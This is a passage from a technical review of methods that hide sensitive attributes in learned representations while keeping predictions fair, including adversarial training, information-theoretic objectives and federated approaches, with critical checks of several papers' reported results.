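A *training adversary* is a classifier that tries to predict the attribute from $Z$ while the encoder learns to defeat it. Wasif, Moore and Cho's *RESFL* (2025), a method for training pedestrian detectors, uses the standard procedure. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the encoder and the target classifier, and $\phi$ those of the adversary. Each round has two updates:

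$$\phi\leftarrow\phi-\eta_\phi\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\nabla_\theta\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}-\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\right).$$

The first training step makes the adversary better at predicting the attribute from the current representation. The second changes the encoder so that the target classifier does better and the adversary does worse.

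Suppose the first number in $Z$ tends to be larger for group 0. The adversary learns to rely on this difference. The gradient of the adversary's loss then shows which change in $Z$ would make the adversary more accurate, and the encoder changes $Z$ in the opposite direction, which brings the two groups' values closer together. The adversary must then rely on another difference, and the process repeats.

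A *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary lets both be updated in one pass. It passes $Z$ to the adversary unchanged but multiplies the gradient returning to the encoder by $-\lambda$. An ordinary optimizer minimizing the loss then trains the adversary to predict the attribute and the encoder to hide it.

If the adversary were always the best possible one, its loss would equal the conditional entropy $H(A\mid Z)$. Apart from a constant, the encoder would then be minimizing

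$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda I(Z;A),\qquad I(Z;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid Z),$$

where the mutual information $I(Z;A)$ is the amount of information that $Z$ reveals about the attribute. If this reaches zero, every prediction made from $Z$ satisfies demographic parity. So a perfect adversary would make a separate loss for demographic parity unnecessary.

Maximizing the adversary's loss can still leave the attribute exposed. An adversary that is confidently wrong about everyone has a very high loss, but anyone who reverses its answers learns the attribute. Some methods therefore push the adversary towards uncertainty. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) does this with "focal entropy", which puts extra weight on making the adversary confuse similar classes, such as people who look alike. It also splits the representation in two and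 trains one part to absorb the private information. The developer then discards that part.

### Why defeating the adversary guarantees little

A real adversary is rarely the best possible one, so its loss is usually above $H(A\mid Z)$. Apart from sampling error,

$$I(Z;A)\ge H(A)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

An adversary's failure therefore doesn't show that the leak is small, because the true leak can be anywhere above this minimum. Wasif and colleagues reverse the inequality, so their guarantee that a high adversary loss limits the leak does not hold.

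The encoder can beat the adversary just because the adversary is limited. If the adversary is linear, the encoder only has to equalize the groups' average representations, which hid nothing from a nonlinear attacker in the earlier two-number example. The adversary also has to learn from an encoder that changes at every step, whereas an attacker gets the finished encoder and can take as long as necessary.

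In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg trained a new classifier on representations from which adversarial training was supposed to have removed certain attributes, and it recovered a substantial amount of information about them. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) describes their result and reports the same failure in models that predict age. The adversary's predictions became less correlated with the true attribute during training, which looked like success. But a new logistic regression, one of the simplest possible attackers, still recovered considerable information about the attribute. The paper explains that the adversary may have had too little capacity, or the attribute may have been correlated with the prediction target.

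A stronger attacker doesn't always succeed. Klein and Nabi trained an encoder to preserve 40 facial attributes in celebrity photographs while hiding who the person was. When the encoder was trained without an adversary, a classifier identified 75.1% of the faces. After adversarial training, a new classifier identified 0.7%, and one with about twice the training adversary's capacity identified 0.9%. Accuracy on the attributes fell from 91% to 90%. The 0.9% is still about 90 times the rate expected from random guessing among 10,177 people, and Klein and Nabi acknowledge that no such test can rule out a better attacker.

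One of their other tests shows why an attacker's accuracy should be compared with a baseline. The target was an image's broad category and the private attribute was its exact class, with 20 categories of five classes each. Predictions from the encoder's output were 82% accurate for the category and 16% for the class, and Klein and Nabi describe 1% as the ideal for the class. But an attacker can predict the category and then guess one of its five classes, which gives $0.82/5=16.4\%$ accuracy. The encoder therefore hid about as much about the class as its accuracy on the category allowed.

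In the other test, on the Adult census data, attackers predicted sex with 62% accuracy from Klein and Nabi's representation and with 65% to 68% from those of seven older methods. Always guessing "male" would have been right about 67% of the time, so the 62% is a sign of a poor attacker and doesn't show that the new method hides sex better.

Methods that add noise also need to be tested against an attacker who obtains many noisy versions of the same features and averages them. Averaging 50 independent versions shrinks the noise by a factor of about seven. *FairNVT* (2026) separates an image model's features into a part for the task and a part for the sensitive attribute, adds random noise to the sensitive part and then combines the two. *FairNVT* tested averages of 5 and 50 versions, as well as attackers with 3 and 10 hidden layers, and reports that the attribute became easier to recover but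 much of the protection held.

### PFA's three networks

Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026), in *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, train for all three goals with a system called PFA, which has three networks. The *generator* is the encoder, which turns each person's data into a representation. The *predictor* uses the representation to predict the target label, and the *discriminator* is the training adversary.

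Let $\hat{y}$ be the predictor's score, and let $d$ be the discriminator's estimated probability that a person belongs to group 1. PFA uses four losses:

| Loss | What it measures | Networks it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | cross-entropy between the label and $\hat{y}$ | predictor, generator |
| Fairness | absolute difference between the groups' average $\hat{y}$ | predictor, generator |
| Privacy | cross-entropy between the group and $d$ | discriminator |
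| Fooling | average of $-\log d-\log(1-d)$ | generator |

The fooling loss is lowest when $d=0.5$, so it rewards the generator for making the discriminator unsure, not for making it confidently wrong. The predictor adds its two losses with equal weight. The generator minimizes a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fooling}}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fairness}},\qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma=1.$$

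The fairness loss is convenient because it changes smoothly with the scores, but it can be zero when approval rates are unequal. If everyone in group 0 scores 0.55, while half of group 1 scores 1 and the other half scores 0.1, both groups average 0.55 and the loss is zero. With a cut-off of 0.5, however, the model approves all of group 0 and half of group 1.

The privacy test has a bigger gap because Ekanayake and colleagues' attacker sees only the predictor's scores, not the representation in which PFA trains the generator to hide the attribute. As with the face classifiers described earlier, the scores can reveal much less about the attribute than the representation does. PFA's results, which include the best accuracy on four of five datasets, therefore don't show how much its representation leaks.

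Ekanayake and colleagues also set each weight to zero in turn to see what each loss contributes. These are some of the results:

| Data | $\alpha,\beta,\gamma$ | Accuracy | Parity gap | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 76.3% | 0.0 points | 96.4% |
| Adult | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 90.9% | 8.8 | 67.7% |
| Adult | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 73.8% | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| COMPAS | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 100.0% | 10.4 | 84.1% |
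| COMPAS | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 99.8% | 3.7 | 99.8% |

In the formula, $\beta$ sets the weight on fooling the attacker, yet on Adult the attacker did worst when $\beta$ was zero. The paper's discussion of the table treats $\beta$ as the fairness weight and $\gamma$ as the privacy weight, which fits the results better but contradicts the formula. Even on that reading, the attacker was right 96.4% of the time in a run that included the privacy loss.

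The COMPAS rows are hard to believe, because PFA predicted reoffending with only 67% accuracy in the main experiments. The two rows also contradict each other if they come from the same test set. A perfect predictor's parity gap equals the base-rate gap, so the first row implies a base-rate gap of 10.4 points. The second row has a parity gap of 3.7 points, so by Zhao and Gordon's inequality, the error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 6.7 points. Women are 19.1% of the data, so the overall error rate must be at least 1.3%, but in the second row it is 0.2%. We therefore can't use these results to determine what each of PFA's losses does.

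### How PFA chooses its weights

PFA adjusts the weights automatically. For each loss it computes

$$g_i=-\frac{\mathcal{L}_i}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{fooling}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{fairness}}}$$

and passes this to Adam, a standard optimizer, as if it were the gradient for that loss's weight. Adam moves a parameter against its gradient, so every weight rises. The intention is that the weight of the largest loss should rise fastest. Ekanayake and colleagues give an example in which the fairness loss is 60% of the total and the others are 25% and 15%, and say that the fairness weight's step will be roughly four times as large as the others.

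Adam mostly cancels this difference. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. On the first update, this equals $g_i$ divided by its own size, so all three weights rise by the same amount whether the share is 60% or 15%. The same is true later if the shares stay steady, so the shares affect the weights only through their changes over time. The weights have to sum to 1, so they must be rescaled after each update, though the printed algorithm omits this step. Adding equal amounts and rescaling moves all the weights towards one third.

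A version without Adam's normalization would behave as intended, but it would depend on the units of each loss. Suppose the prediction loss is 0.35, the fooling loss is 1.39 and the fairness loss is 0.05. Their shares of the total are about 20%, 78% and 3%, so the fooling weight rises fastest. But 1.39 is the lowest value the fooling loss can take ($2\ln 2$), so the discriminator is already completely fooled and further pressure achieves nothing. If the developer measures the fairness gap in percentage points, the fairness loss becomes 5 and its share jumps to 74%, so the fairness weight now rises fastest even though the model is the same.

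The rule doesn't account for whether a large loss can be reduced, whether a small one could easily be reduced further, or whether improving one goal would harm another. It therefore can't guarantee a model on the *Pareto front*, the set of models that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. Ekanayake and colleagues call the rule a greedy heuristic and don't claim that it finds a global optimum.

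In practice, much of the balancing happens after training. From 50 configurations, the researchers kept the five most accurate that had a parity gap of at most 5% and an attacker accuracy of at most 65%, or that came closest to these limits. This selection method is sensible and would work with any way of generating candidates.

The main advantage claimed for the rule is speed. It found a qualifying model 16 times faster than a grid search on a small credit dataset, and over 50 times faster on a large pay dataset. However, the grid had 21 values for each weight, or 9,261 combinations, and only the 231 that sum to 1 were needed. A grid of just those would be 40 times smaller, which would remove most or all of the advantage.

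### Information bounds instead of an adversary

Mutual information covers every possible attacker, so a method that could reduce $I(Z;A)$ directly would avoid the adversary's main weakness. The University of Toronto's *Privacy and Fairness in Model Partitioning* describes one such method, which Tianhang Zheng published in 2022. It is for models that run partly on a user's device and partly on a server. The method reduces both $I(Z;A)$ and $I(\hat{Y};A)$, and its privacy guarantee for an attribute with $k$ possible values is

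$$\Pr(\text{attacker is right})\le\frac{I(Z;A)+\log 2}{\log k}.$$

If the attribute has two values, the right side of the bound is at least 1, so it guarantees nothing. If the attribute has ten values and the representation leaks no information about it, the bound still allows an attacker to guess correctly 30% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

For two equally large groups, a standard inequality (Pinsker's) gives a much better limit:

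$$\mathrm{Adv}\le\sqrt{2\,I(Z;A)},$$

with the information measured in natural units. The perfect lender's decisions carry 0.0201 units of information about the group, so the limit is 0.2005, and the true advantage is 0.2. A very small amount of information can therefore support a noticeable attack.

Machado de Freitas and Geiger (2022), in *FUNCK*, bring together a family of training objectives built from four quantities:

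| Quantity | Meaning | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| $I(Z;Y\mid A)$ | what $Z$ adds about the label for someone who knows the group | accuracy, so make it large |
| $I(Z;A)$ | what $Z$ reveals about the group | privacy and demographic parity, so make it small |
| $I(Z;X\mid A)$ | what $Z$ keeps of the input besides the group | usefulness for unplanned tasks, so make it large |
| $I(Z;X)$ | everything that $Z$ keeps of the input | compression, so make it small |

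Privacy and fairness share a term because the only fairness criterion in this family of objectives is demographic parity, not equalised odds.

The members of the family combine the terms differently. Each method below minimizes its objective, with positive weights:

| Method | Objective |
|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | $I(Z;X)-\beta I(Z;Y)$ |
| Privacy funnel | $\delta I(Z;A)-(1-\delta)I(Z;X)$ |
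| Conditional privacy funnel | $I(Z;A)-\gamma I(Z;X\mid A)$ |
| Conditional fairness bottleneck | $I(Z;A)+I(Z;X\mid A,Y)-\beta I(Z;Y\mid A)$ |
| Conditional privacy funnel with side information (CPFSI) | $I(Z;A)-\gamma I(Z;X\mid A)-\beta I(Z;Y\mid A)$ |

The information bottleneck keeps only the information that predicts the label, whether or not it also reveals the group. A privacy funnel keeps as much of the input as possible except for information about the group. The conditional fairness bottleneck keeps only the information that helps with one task. Machado de Freitas and Geiger introduced CPFSI, a privacy funnel whose objective also rewards predicting the label.

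Their combined objective covers the three conditional methods:

$$(1-\delta)I(Z;X)+\delta I(Z;A)-\gamma I(Z;X\mid A)-\beta I(Z;Y\mid A).$$

It has fewer free choices than it appears to. Since the encoder sees only $X$, everything $Z$ reveals about the input divides into what it reveals about the group and what it reveals besides the group: $I(Z;X)=I(Z;A)+I(Z;X\mid A)$. Substituting this and writing $\alpha$ for $\gamma+\delta$ gives

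$$I(Z;A)+(1-\alpha)I(Z;X\mid A)-\beta I(Z;Y\mid A).$$

Only two weights remain. The objective penalizes extra detail about the input when $\alpha$ is below 1, as a bottleneck does, and rewards it when $\alpha$ is above 1, as a funnel does.

### Why the objective conditions on the group

Maximizing $I(Z;Y)$ would reward the encoder for including the group in $Z$ whenever the group helps predict the label, as it does for the lender. Conditioning on $A$ removes this reward, because $I(Z;Y \mid A)$ counts only the information $Z$ adds about $Y$ when the group is already known.

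But this can produce a representation that is useless without the group. Suppose the lender's encoder outputs 1 for repayers in group 0 and defaulters in group 1, and 0 for everyone else. It outputs 1 for 60% of each group, so $Z$ is independent of the group. A classifier given both $Z$ and the group can predict repayment perfectly, but one given only $Z$ does no better than chance, because half of the people with each output repay.

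If the classifier also receives the group as an input, its predictions are perfect, so approval rates are again 60% and 40%. A perfectly private representation therefore doesn't ensure demographic parity if the classifier gets the group from another source. Machado de Freitas and Geiger warn that information about the label may be accessible only together with the attribute, and this encoder is the extreme case.

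### Making the objective trainable

Mutual information is usually impossible to calculate for large inputs, so Machado de Freitas and Geiger replace each term with a bound that a neural network can optimize. For each input, the encoder outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve and draws $Z$ from it. The bounds are

$$I(Z;X)\le\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,q(z)\big)\right],$$
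$$I(Z;X\mid A)\ge H(X\mid A)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(x\mid z,a)\right],$$
$$I(Z;Y\mid A)\ge H(Y\mid A)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(y\mid z,a)\right].$$

The first compares the encoder's distribution for each input with a fixed one, $q(z)$. If every input produces the same distribution, $Z$ carries no information. The second uses a decoder that reconstructs the input from $Z$ and the group, and the third uses a classifier that predicts the label from the same two variables. The more accurate the decoder and classifier are, the more information $Z$ must have kept.

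The entropies $H(X\mid A)$ and $H(Y\mid A)$ belong to the data, so training can ignore them. What remains is the average of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,q(z)\big)-\alpha\log q(x\mid z,a)-\beta\log q(y\mid z,a).$$

The encoder, decoder and classifier all minimize this loss together. No network tries to defeat another, which avoids the instability of adversarial training.

Subtracting the second bound from the first gives a maximum for the leak:

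$$I(Z;A)\le\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,q(z)\big)-\log q(x\mid z,a)\right]-H(X\mid A).$$

A poor decoder makes the leak look larger than it is, and a poor adversary makes it look smaller. The last term is unknown for real data, so a developer can't determine the maximum from the training loss and still needs to run a separate attack.

### What 6,000 models showed

Machado de Freitas and Geiger trained over 6,000 models on four datasets: US and Dutch census records, credit records and COMPAS. They varied the weights from 1 to 1,024 for most methods and repeated each setting with five random starts. They then trained new logistic regressions and random forests to predict the label and the protected attribute from each representation.

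For every kind of model on the credit data, representations that leaked more about the attribute also led to larger parity gaps, as we would expect if one mutual-information term serves both goals. But the methods designed for fairness consistently leaked less than the privacy funnel. The funnel is designed to preserve the input for any future task, and much of a detailed input is informative about sex or race. The conditional fairness bottleneck had the smallest parity gaps on most datasets, but its representations lost most of the information about the input.

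CPFSI fell in between. On the US census data, it had high accuracy and a small parity gap, but a simple model could reconstruct the input well from its representations. So a hospital that wants to share scans for unknown future tasks has reason to accept more leakage than a lender with a single task. A method called a "privacy funnel" won't necessarily leak the least.

The classifiers in CPFSI and the conditional fairness bottleneck take the group as an input, coded as 0 or 1. Machado de Freitas and Geiger tried entering 1/2 for everybody when making predictions. Compared with entering the true group, this consistently reduced the parity gap while maintaining accuracy, and users didn't have to supply the group. These encoders evidently didn't learn the useless representation in the lender example.

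In the experiments, longer representations could leak more information without being much more accurate. Differences between methods were hard to see on small datasets, and the researchers couldn't learn useful representations at all on a German credit dataset with 1,000 people. They report substantial leakage overall and caution that conclusions about an objective may not apply to the bound that a network actually optimizes.

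### Optimizing the encoder without a neural network

If the data have only a few possible values, a developer can optimize the encoder directly. Jin and Lai, in *Privacy Preserving Inference with Fair Representations*, consider a device that replaces its data $X$ with a random output $Z$ before sending anything to a cloud service. They choose the probability of each output for each input so as to maximize

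$$I(Z;Y)-\alpha I(Z;A)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[d(X,Z)].$$

They call the second term bias and the third privacy leakage. $d$ measures how much the output reveals about the raw data, so their "privacy" is broader than attribute privacy. They treat leakage of the attribute as a fairness problem. If the developer chooses $d$ so that the last expectation equals $I(Z;X)$, the objective becomes an information bottleneck with an added penalty for revealing the group.

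The problem has many local optima. Jin and Lai's algorithm improves one set of probabilities at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. In a synthetic example with nine inputs and eleven outputs, it converged within 30 iterations and always found a better solution than gradient ascent. Increasing $\alpha$ reduced $I(Z;A)$, as expected.

This approach calculates the information exactly, so it needs no adversary or variational bound. But like the perfectly private encoders described earlier, it requires the true joint distribution of data, labels and attributes. It also needs one probability for every pair of input and output: 99 in this example, and too many to be practical for photographs. Jin and Lai tested only synthetic distributions and didn't report a classifier's accuracy or an attacker's success.

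### Training across several organizations

In *federated learning*, several organizations or devices ("clients") train a shared model. Each client trains on its own records and sends only its model updates to a central server. The raw data stays local, but the model can still learn to encode sex or race.

RESFL combines this arrangement with a gradient reversal adversary. Each client trains a pedestrian detector while an adversary tries to predict skin tone from its features. The detector also estimates how uncertain it is about people in each skin-tone group. The client reports the difference between the highest and lowest group uncertainty, divided by the average, and the server gives more weight to clients with a smaller number $u_i$:

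$$\text{weight of client }i\;\propto\;e^{-2u_i}.$$

A client whose number is 0.5 lower gets 2.7 times as much weight. This favours clients whose models are about equally confident for all groups, even if those models are less accurate for some. For example, a detector can be equally confident about two groups but miss more people in one of them.

Wasif and colleagues tested RESFL on 32,000 photographs covering ten levels of skin tone. Detection accuracy is mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 1. The fairness gap is the difference between the highest and lowest true positive rates among the groups.

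| Method | Detection accuracy | Fairness gap | Skin tone inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated training | 0.638 | 23.6 points | 44.3% |
| With differential privacy | 0.461 | 28.8 | 26.3% |
| RESFL | 0.665 | 19.6 | 18.3% |

RESFL did better than ordinary federated training on all three measures, but slightly worse on a second fairness measure, which uses the ratio of the true positive rates. Some information about skin tone remained, because the attack still did better than random guessing, which is right 10% of the time with ten levels. The paper describes the attack in two ways, once as using the clients' updates and once as using the detector's internal features. Only an attack on the features would measure what the representation leaks.

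The membership inference results suggest another problem. On a test where guessing is right 50% of the time, Wasif and colleagues report that the attack was right 33% of the time against ordinary training and 21% against RESFL, and they count the drop as an improvement. An attacker who reversed those answers would be right 67% of the time against ordinary training and 79% against RESFL, so RESFL would be the less private model.

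In a further experiment, the researchers varied the weight on the adversary and kept the fairness weight at 0.1:

| Adversary's weight | Detection accuracy | Fairness gap | Skin tone inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.665 | 19.6 points | 18.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.643 | 31.4 | 14.7% |
| 1 | 0.584 | 41.5 | 16.6% |

Raising the weight on hiding skin tone from 0.01 to 0.1 made skin tone harder to infer but widened the fairness gap by almost 12 points. Raising it to 1 made accuracy, fairness and privacy all worse than at 0.1, so a higher weight does not always hide an attribute better.

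Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *FedPF*, protect something else. Their method hides people's recorded attributes during training, not the attribute information in the finished representation. Each client randomly changes some of the recorded attributes before using them to enforce fairness. With two groups, it keeps the true value with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}},$$

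where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. A "learner" then minimizes prediction errors plus a penalty for unfairness, and an "auditor" raises the penalty when the model treats the recorded groups too differently.

Wrong group labels make unfairness harder to detect. If the groups are equally large, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. A true gap of 20 points looks like 9 points with $\varepsilon=1$ and 1 point with $\varepsilon=0.1$. The auditor could correct for this because the factor is known, but the correction magnifies sampling error. To measure the gap as precisely as with true labels, the auditor would need about 5 times as many people with $\varepsilon=1$ and 400 times as many with $\varepsilon=0.1$.

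Sun and colleagues' results on the Adult data fit this explanation. The table shows the gap between age groups on a scale from 0 to 1, with the best result from four other methods for comparison:

| $\varepsilon$ | True attribute kept | FedPF's gap | Smallest gap among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 0.711 | 0.656 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.715 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.690 | 0.745 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.396 | 0.783 |
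| 100 | practically 100% | 0.368 | 0.827 |

FedPF's accuracy was about 84% throughout. The large improvements in fairness appear only when $\varepsilon$ is at least 10, where the method changes almost nobody's recorded attribute. FedPF had the second-lowest discrimination at the two strictest settings, although according to the paper's abstract it kept the lowest even under strict privacy. Most of the gaps varied by about 0.2 between runs, so the differences at strict settings may be due to chance. The paper's headline result, a 42.9% reduction in discrimination on bank records, comes from an experiment without privacy protection.

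## What happens when fairness and privacy concern different attributes?

Developers often need to hide one attribute and treat people fairly with respect to another. A hospital might want its diagnoses to be equally accurate for young and old patients, and to stop outsiders from inferring patients' race from the representations of their scans. Here the protected attribute $A$ is age and the private attribute $P$ is race.

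The hospital can't tell from the results for $P=A$ whether these goals conflict. Hiding race can make the diagnoses more or less fair across age groups. The effect depends largely on whether the information that reveals race is more useful for diagnosing one age group than the other.

### How hiding one attribute can create a gap in another

Suppose a lender has two groups of 500 applicants. Half of each group would repay, and half of each group has a chronic illness, which the lender wants to hide. For group 0, the lender has salary records that predict repayment with 90% accuracy and are unrelated to illness. For group 1, it has records of bill payments, which are also 90% accurate. But these records make some ill people look less reliable than they are, and some healthy people more reliable:

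| Group 1 applicants | Clean bill record | Missed bills |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, would repay | 125 | 0 |
| Ill, would repay | 100 | 25 |
| Healthy, would default | 25 | 100 |
| Ill, would default | 0 | 125 |

If the lender approves everyone in group 1 with a clean record, it predicts correctly for 450 of the 500 people. Its predictions are then 90% accurate for both groups, which satisfies accuracy parity. But 60% of the healthy people in group 1 have a clean record, compared with 40% of the ill, so the record is evidence about whether someone is ill.

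To hide illness completely, the encoder has to discard the bill records. For group 1, the lender can then use only how long people have lived at their address, which predicts repayment correctly for 60% of the people in every cell of the table. Accuracy therefore falls to 60% in group 1 but stays at 90% in group 0, a gap of 30 points. No combination of the two features does better if the predictions must reveal nothing about illness.

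Across all 1,000 applicants, the attacker's advantage was only 0.1, so removing even a small leak can cause a large loss. The loss arises because the bill record mixes information about repayment with information about illness. Zhao and Gordon's inequality doesn't imply this loss, because ill and healthy applicants repay at the same rate. A better source of data on group 1 could make the lender accurate, fair and private at once.

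### When hiding an attribute narrows the gap

Hiding an attribute can also help a group for whom that attribute was misleading. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) trained small neural networks to predict whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick. One model also received a label for whether the person wore earrings, and the other didn't.

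| People in the photographs | Share | Accuracy with the earrings label | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Whether someone wears earrings helps predict whether they wear lipstick. Removing the information about earrings made the model less accurate for people who wore both or neither, and more accurate for people who wore only one.

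The effect on fairness therefore depends on how often the clue is right in each protected group. Suppose that in one group 45% of people wear both, 45% wear neither, and 5% wear each item alone, while in another group each of these four combinations accounts for 25%. If the accuracies in the table apply to both groups, removing the label lowers accuracy from 87% to 82% in the first group and raises it from 73% to 78% in the second. The accuracy gap between the groups shrinks from 13.5 points to 4.4.

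Concept erasure can affect accuracy in a similar way to removing a label, although removing a label doesn't hide the attribute from an attacker. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear eraser called LEACE. In its two-dimensional example, the attribute to be erased is more common among positive cases. Erasing it makes positive cases that have the attribute overlap with negative cases that lack it. Both groups are again people for whom the attribute was a useful clue.

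Khani and Liang also showed that a clue can matter even when other features fully determine the label. Suppose the label is $y=2z_1+2z_2+2z_3$ and the clue is $s=z_1+2z_2-2z_3$. The only training example has $z_1=1$, $z_2=z_3=0$, so $s=1$ and $y=2$. Many models fit this example, and standard training tends to pick the one with the smallest weights:

$$\text{without the clue: }\hat{y}=2z_1,\qquad \text{with it: }\hat{y}=z_1+s=2z_1+2z_2-2z_3.$$

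With the clue, the model puts the right weight on $z_2$ and a badly wrong one on $z_3$. Removing the clue therefore hurts a group whose members differ mainly in $z_2$ and helps a group whose members differ mainly in $z_3$. More training data reduced this effect in the experiments.

If a model has two such clues, removing one can make it rely more on the other. When Khani and Liang removed a label for hair colour, accuracy for people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%, because the model relied more on earrings. Similarly, a model that can no longer use $P$ may rely more on features that reveal $A$.

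A strong correlation between $P$ and $A$ limits this for demographic parity. Suppose each attribute splits the population in half, and the two differ for a share $\varepsilon$ of people. The people with $A=1$ are then the same as the people with $P=1$, except for a fraction $\varepsilon$, so the two sets' approval rates differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The same is true for $A=0$ and $P=0$. If the representation reveals nothing about $P$, then

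$$\Delta_{\mathrm{parity}}\le 2\varepsilon$$

for the protected attribute. With 5% disagreement the gap is at most 10 points, but with 25% it can be as large as 50. So hiding a loosely related attribute guarantees very little about fairness.

### Two adversaries and four tasks

Paul and colleagues were the first to measure how accuracy, group fairness and attribute privacy interact in computer vision. They trained each encoder against two adversaries, one predicting the protected attribute and the other the private attribute:

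$$\min_{\text{encoder, classifier}}\;\max_{\text{adversaries}}\;\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}-\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{A}-\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{P}\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{A}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{P}$ are the adversaries' prediction losses, $\alpha$ is the weight on fairness and $\beta$ is the weight on privacy.

Both adversaries receive the true label as well as the representation. If the encoder completely defeats the fairness adversary, the representation contains no information about $A$ among people with the same label, so every prediction made from it satisfies equalised odds. The privacy adversary receives the label because a real attacker could usually predict it from the representation. The encoder therefore gets no reward for hiding what the label itself reveals about $P$.

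| Task | Target | Protected attribute | Private attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA age | age of a celebrity | gender | skin colour |
| CelebA face recognition | identity | gender | skin colour |
| EyePACS (retinal photographs) | diabetic eye disease that needs referral | skin colour | image quality |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | fluid around the lungs | age | race |

Image quality is a proxy for where a photograph was taken, since places with less developed equipment tend to produce worse images. For CelebA age, the researchers measured accuracy and the accuracy gap between groups. For the other tasks, they measured the true positive rate and its largest gap between groups.

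Each weight was either zero or one of ten values from 0.01 to 10, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. The researchers trained each of the 121 combinations with three random seeds. They then trained a new linear classifier to infer the private attribute and recorded its balanced accuracy. In the table below, the first number in each cell comes from the model trained without adversaries, and the second is the best value in the grid.

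| Task | Accuracy or true positive rate | Gap between groups | Attacker's balanced accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA age | 74.3% → 76.3% | 9.3 → 4.1 points | 82.5% → 70.3% | 50% |
| Face recognition | 85.7% → 85.7% | 7.5 → 1.9 | 69.9% → 65.4% | 50% |
| EyePACS | 63.3% → 70.0% | 21.0 → 8.0 | 79.8% → 67.8% | 33% |
| CheXpert | 62.7% → 67.2% | 25.0 → 14.6 | 38.7% → 33.5% | 25% |

Fairness improved much more than privacy. The best models closed 42% to 75% of the gap between groups, but removed only 23% to 38% of the attacker's margin over chance. The attacker still had an advantage of 0.41 against the most private model for CelebA age.

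### When the goals moved together

Paul and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each pair of goals across the models. A positive correlation means that the two goals tended to improve together.

| Task | Utility and fairness | Utility and privacy | Fairness and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA age | +0.50 | −0.01 | −0.14 |
| Face recognition | −0.92 | −0.08 | +0.15 |
| EyePACS | +0.58 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
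| CheXpert | −0.02 | +0.07 | +0.03 |

The correlations between fairness and privacy are all weak. If each combination of weights counts once, a correlation smaller than about 0.18 is hard to distinguish from zero, and only the EyePACS correlation is larger.

But two opposite effects can produce a weak correlation. When the fairness weight was zero, moderate privacy weights narrowed the gap between groups for both CelebA age and EyePACS, while the highest privacy weights made it wider than it was without an adversary. For face recognition and CheXpert, training for privacy alone narrowed the gap slightly. So whether hiding $P$ helps fairness can depend on the privacy weight, even for one task and one dataset.

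Using the fairness and privacy adversaries together gave the fairest model in every task except CheXpert, where using the fairness adversary alone gave a fairer one. Using both also usually hid the private attribute best, but for CelebA age, training for fairness across genders made skin colour easier to infer. For CheXpert, the age adversary generally hid race better than the race adversary did.

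The negative correlation between utility and privacy in the EyePACS results can be misleading, because training for privacy never reduced utility. It raised utility, though by less than training for fairness did.

Paul and colleagues conclude that these interactions are more complex than a simple trade-off and depend heavily on the data. They suggest that developers may benefit from intervening on both attributes at once.

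### How strong is the evidence?

Only CelebA age and EyePACS had clearly positive correlations between utility and fairness, probably in large part because of how the researchers built the datasets. For both tasks, they made the training data less balanced than the original collections but tested on balanced data. Fairness training could then correct the artificial skew and improve accuracy at the same time, as it did in the face-classifier experiments of Tian and colleagues. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that the balancing may have contributed, but point out that no model did worse than the baseline on CheXpert, whose test set they left unbalanced.

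That reply is weaker than it looks, because utility for CheXpert is the true positive rate. A model can raise this rate by diagnosing disease more often, and one that diagnoses everybody scores 100% with no gap between groups. The researchers held the false positive rate fixed for face recognition but don't report doing so for the two medical tasks, so some of the apparent improvement in utility and fairness might come with more false positives.

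Balanced test sets also remove the correlations between the label and the two attributes. Those correlations help determine whether the goals conflict, so the same models could behave quite differently on ordinary patients or photographs.

The privacy results come from a linear attacker, which is weaker than the three-layer networks used as adversaries in training. With a nonlinear attacker, the drop from 83% to 70% for CelebA age might be smaller, and the correlations with privacy could change too.

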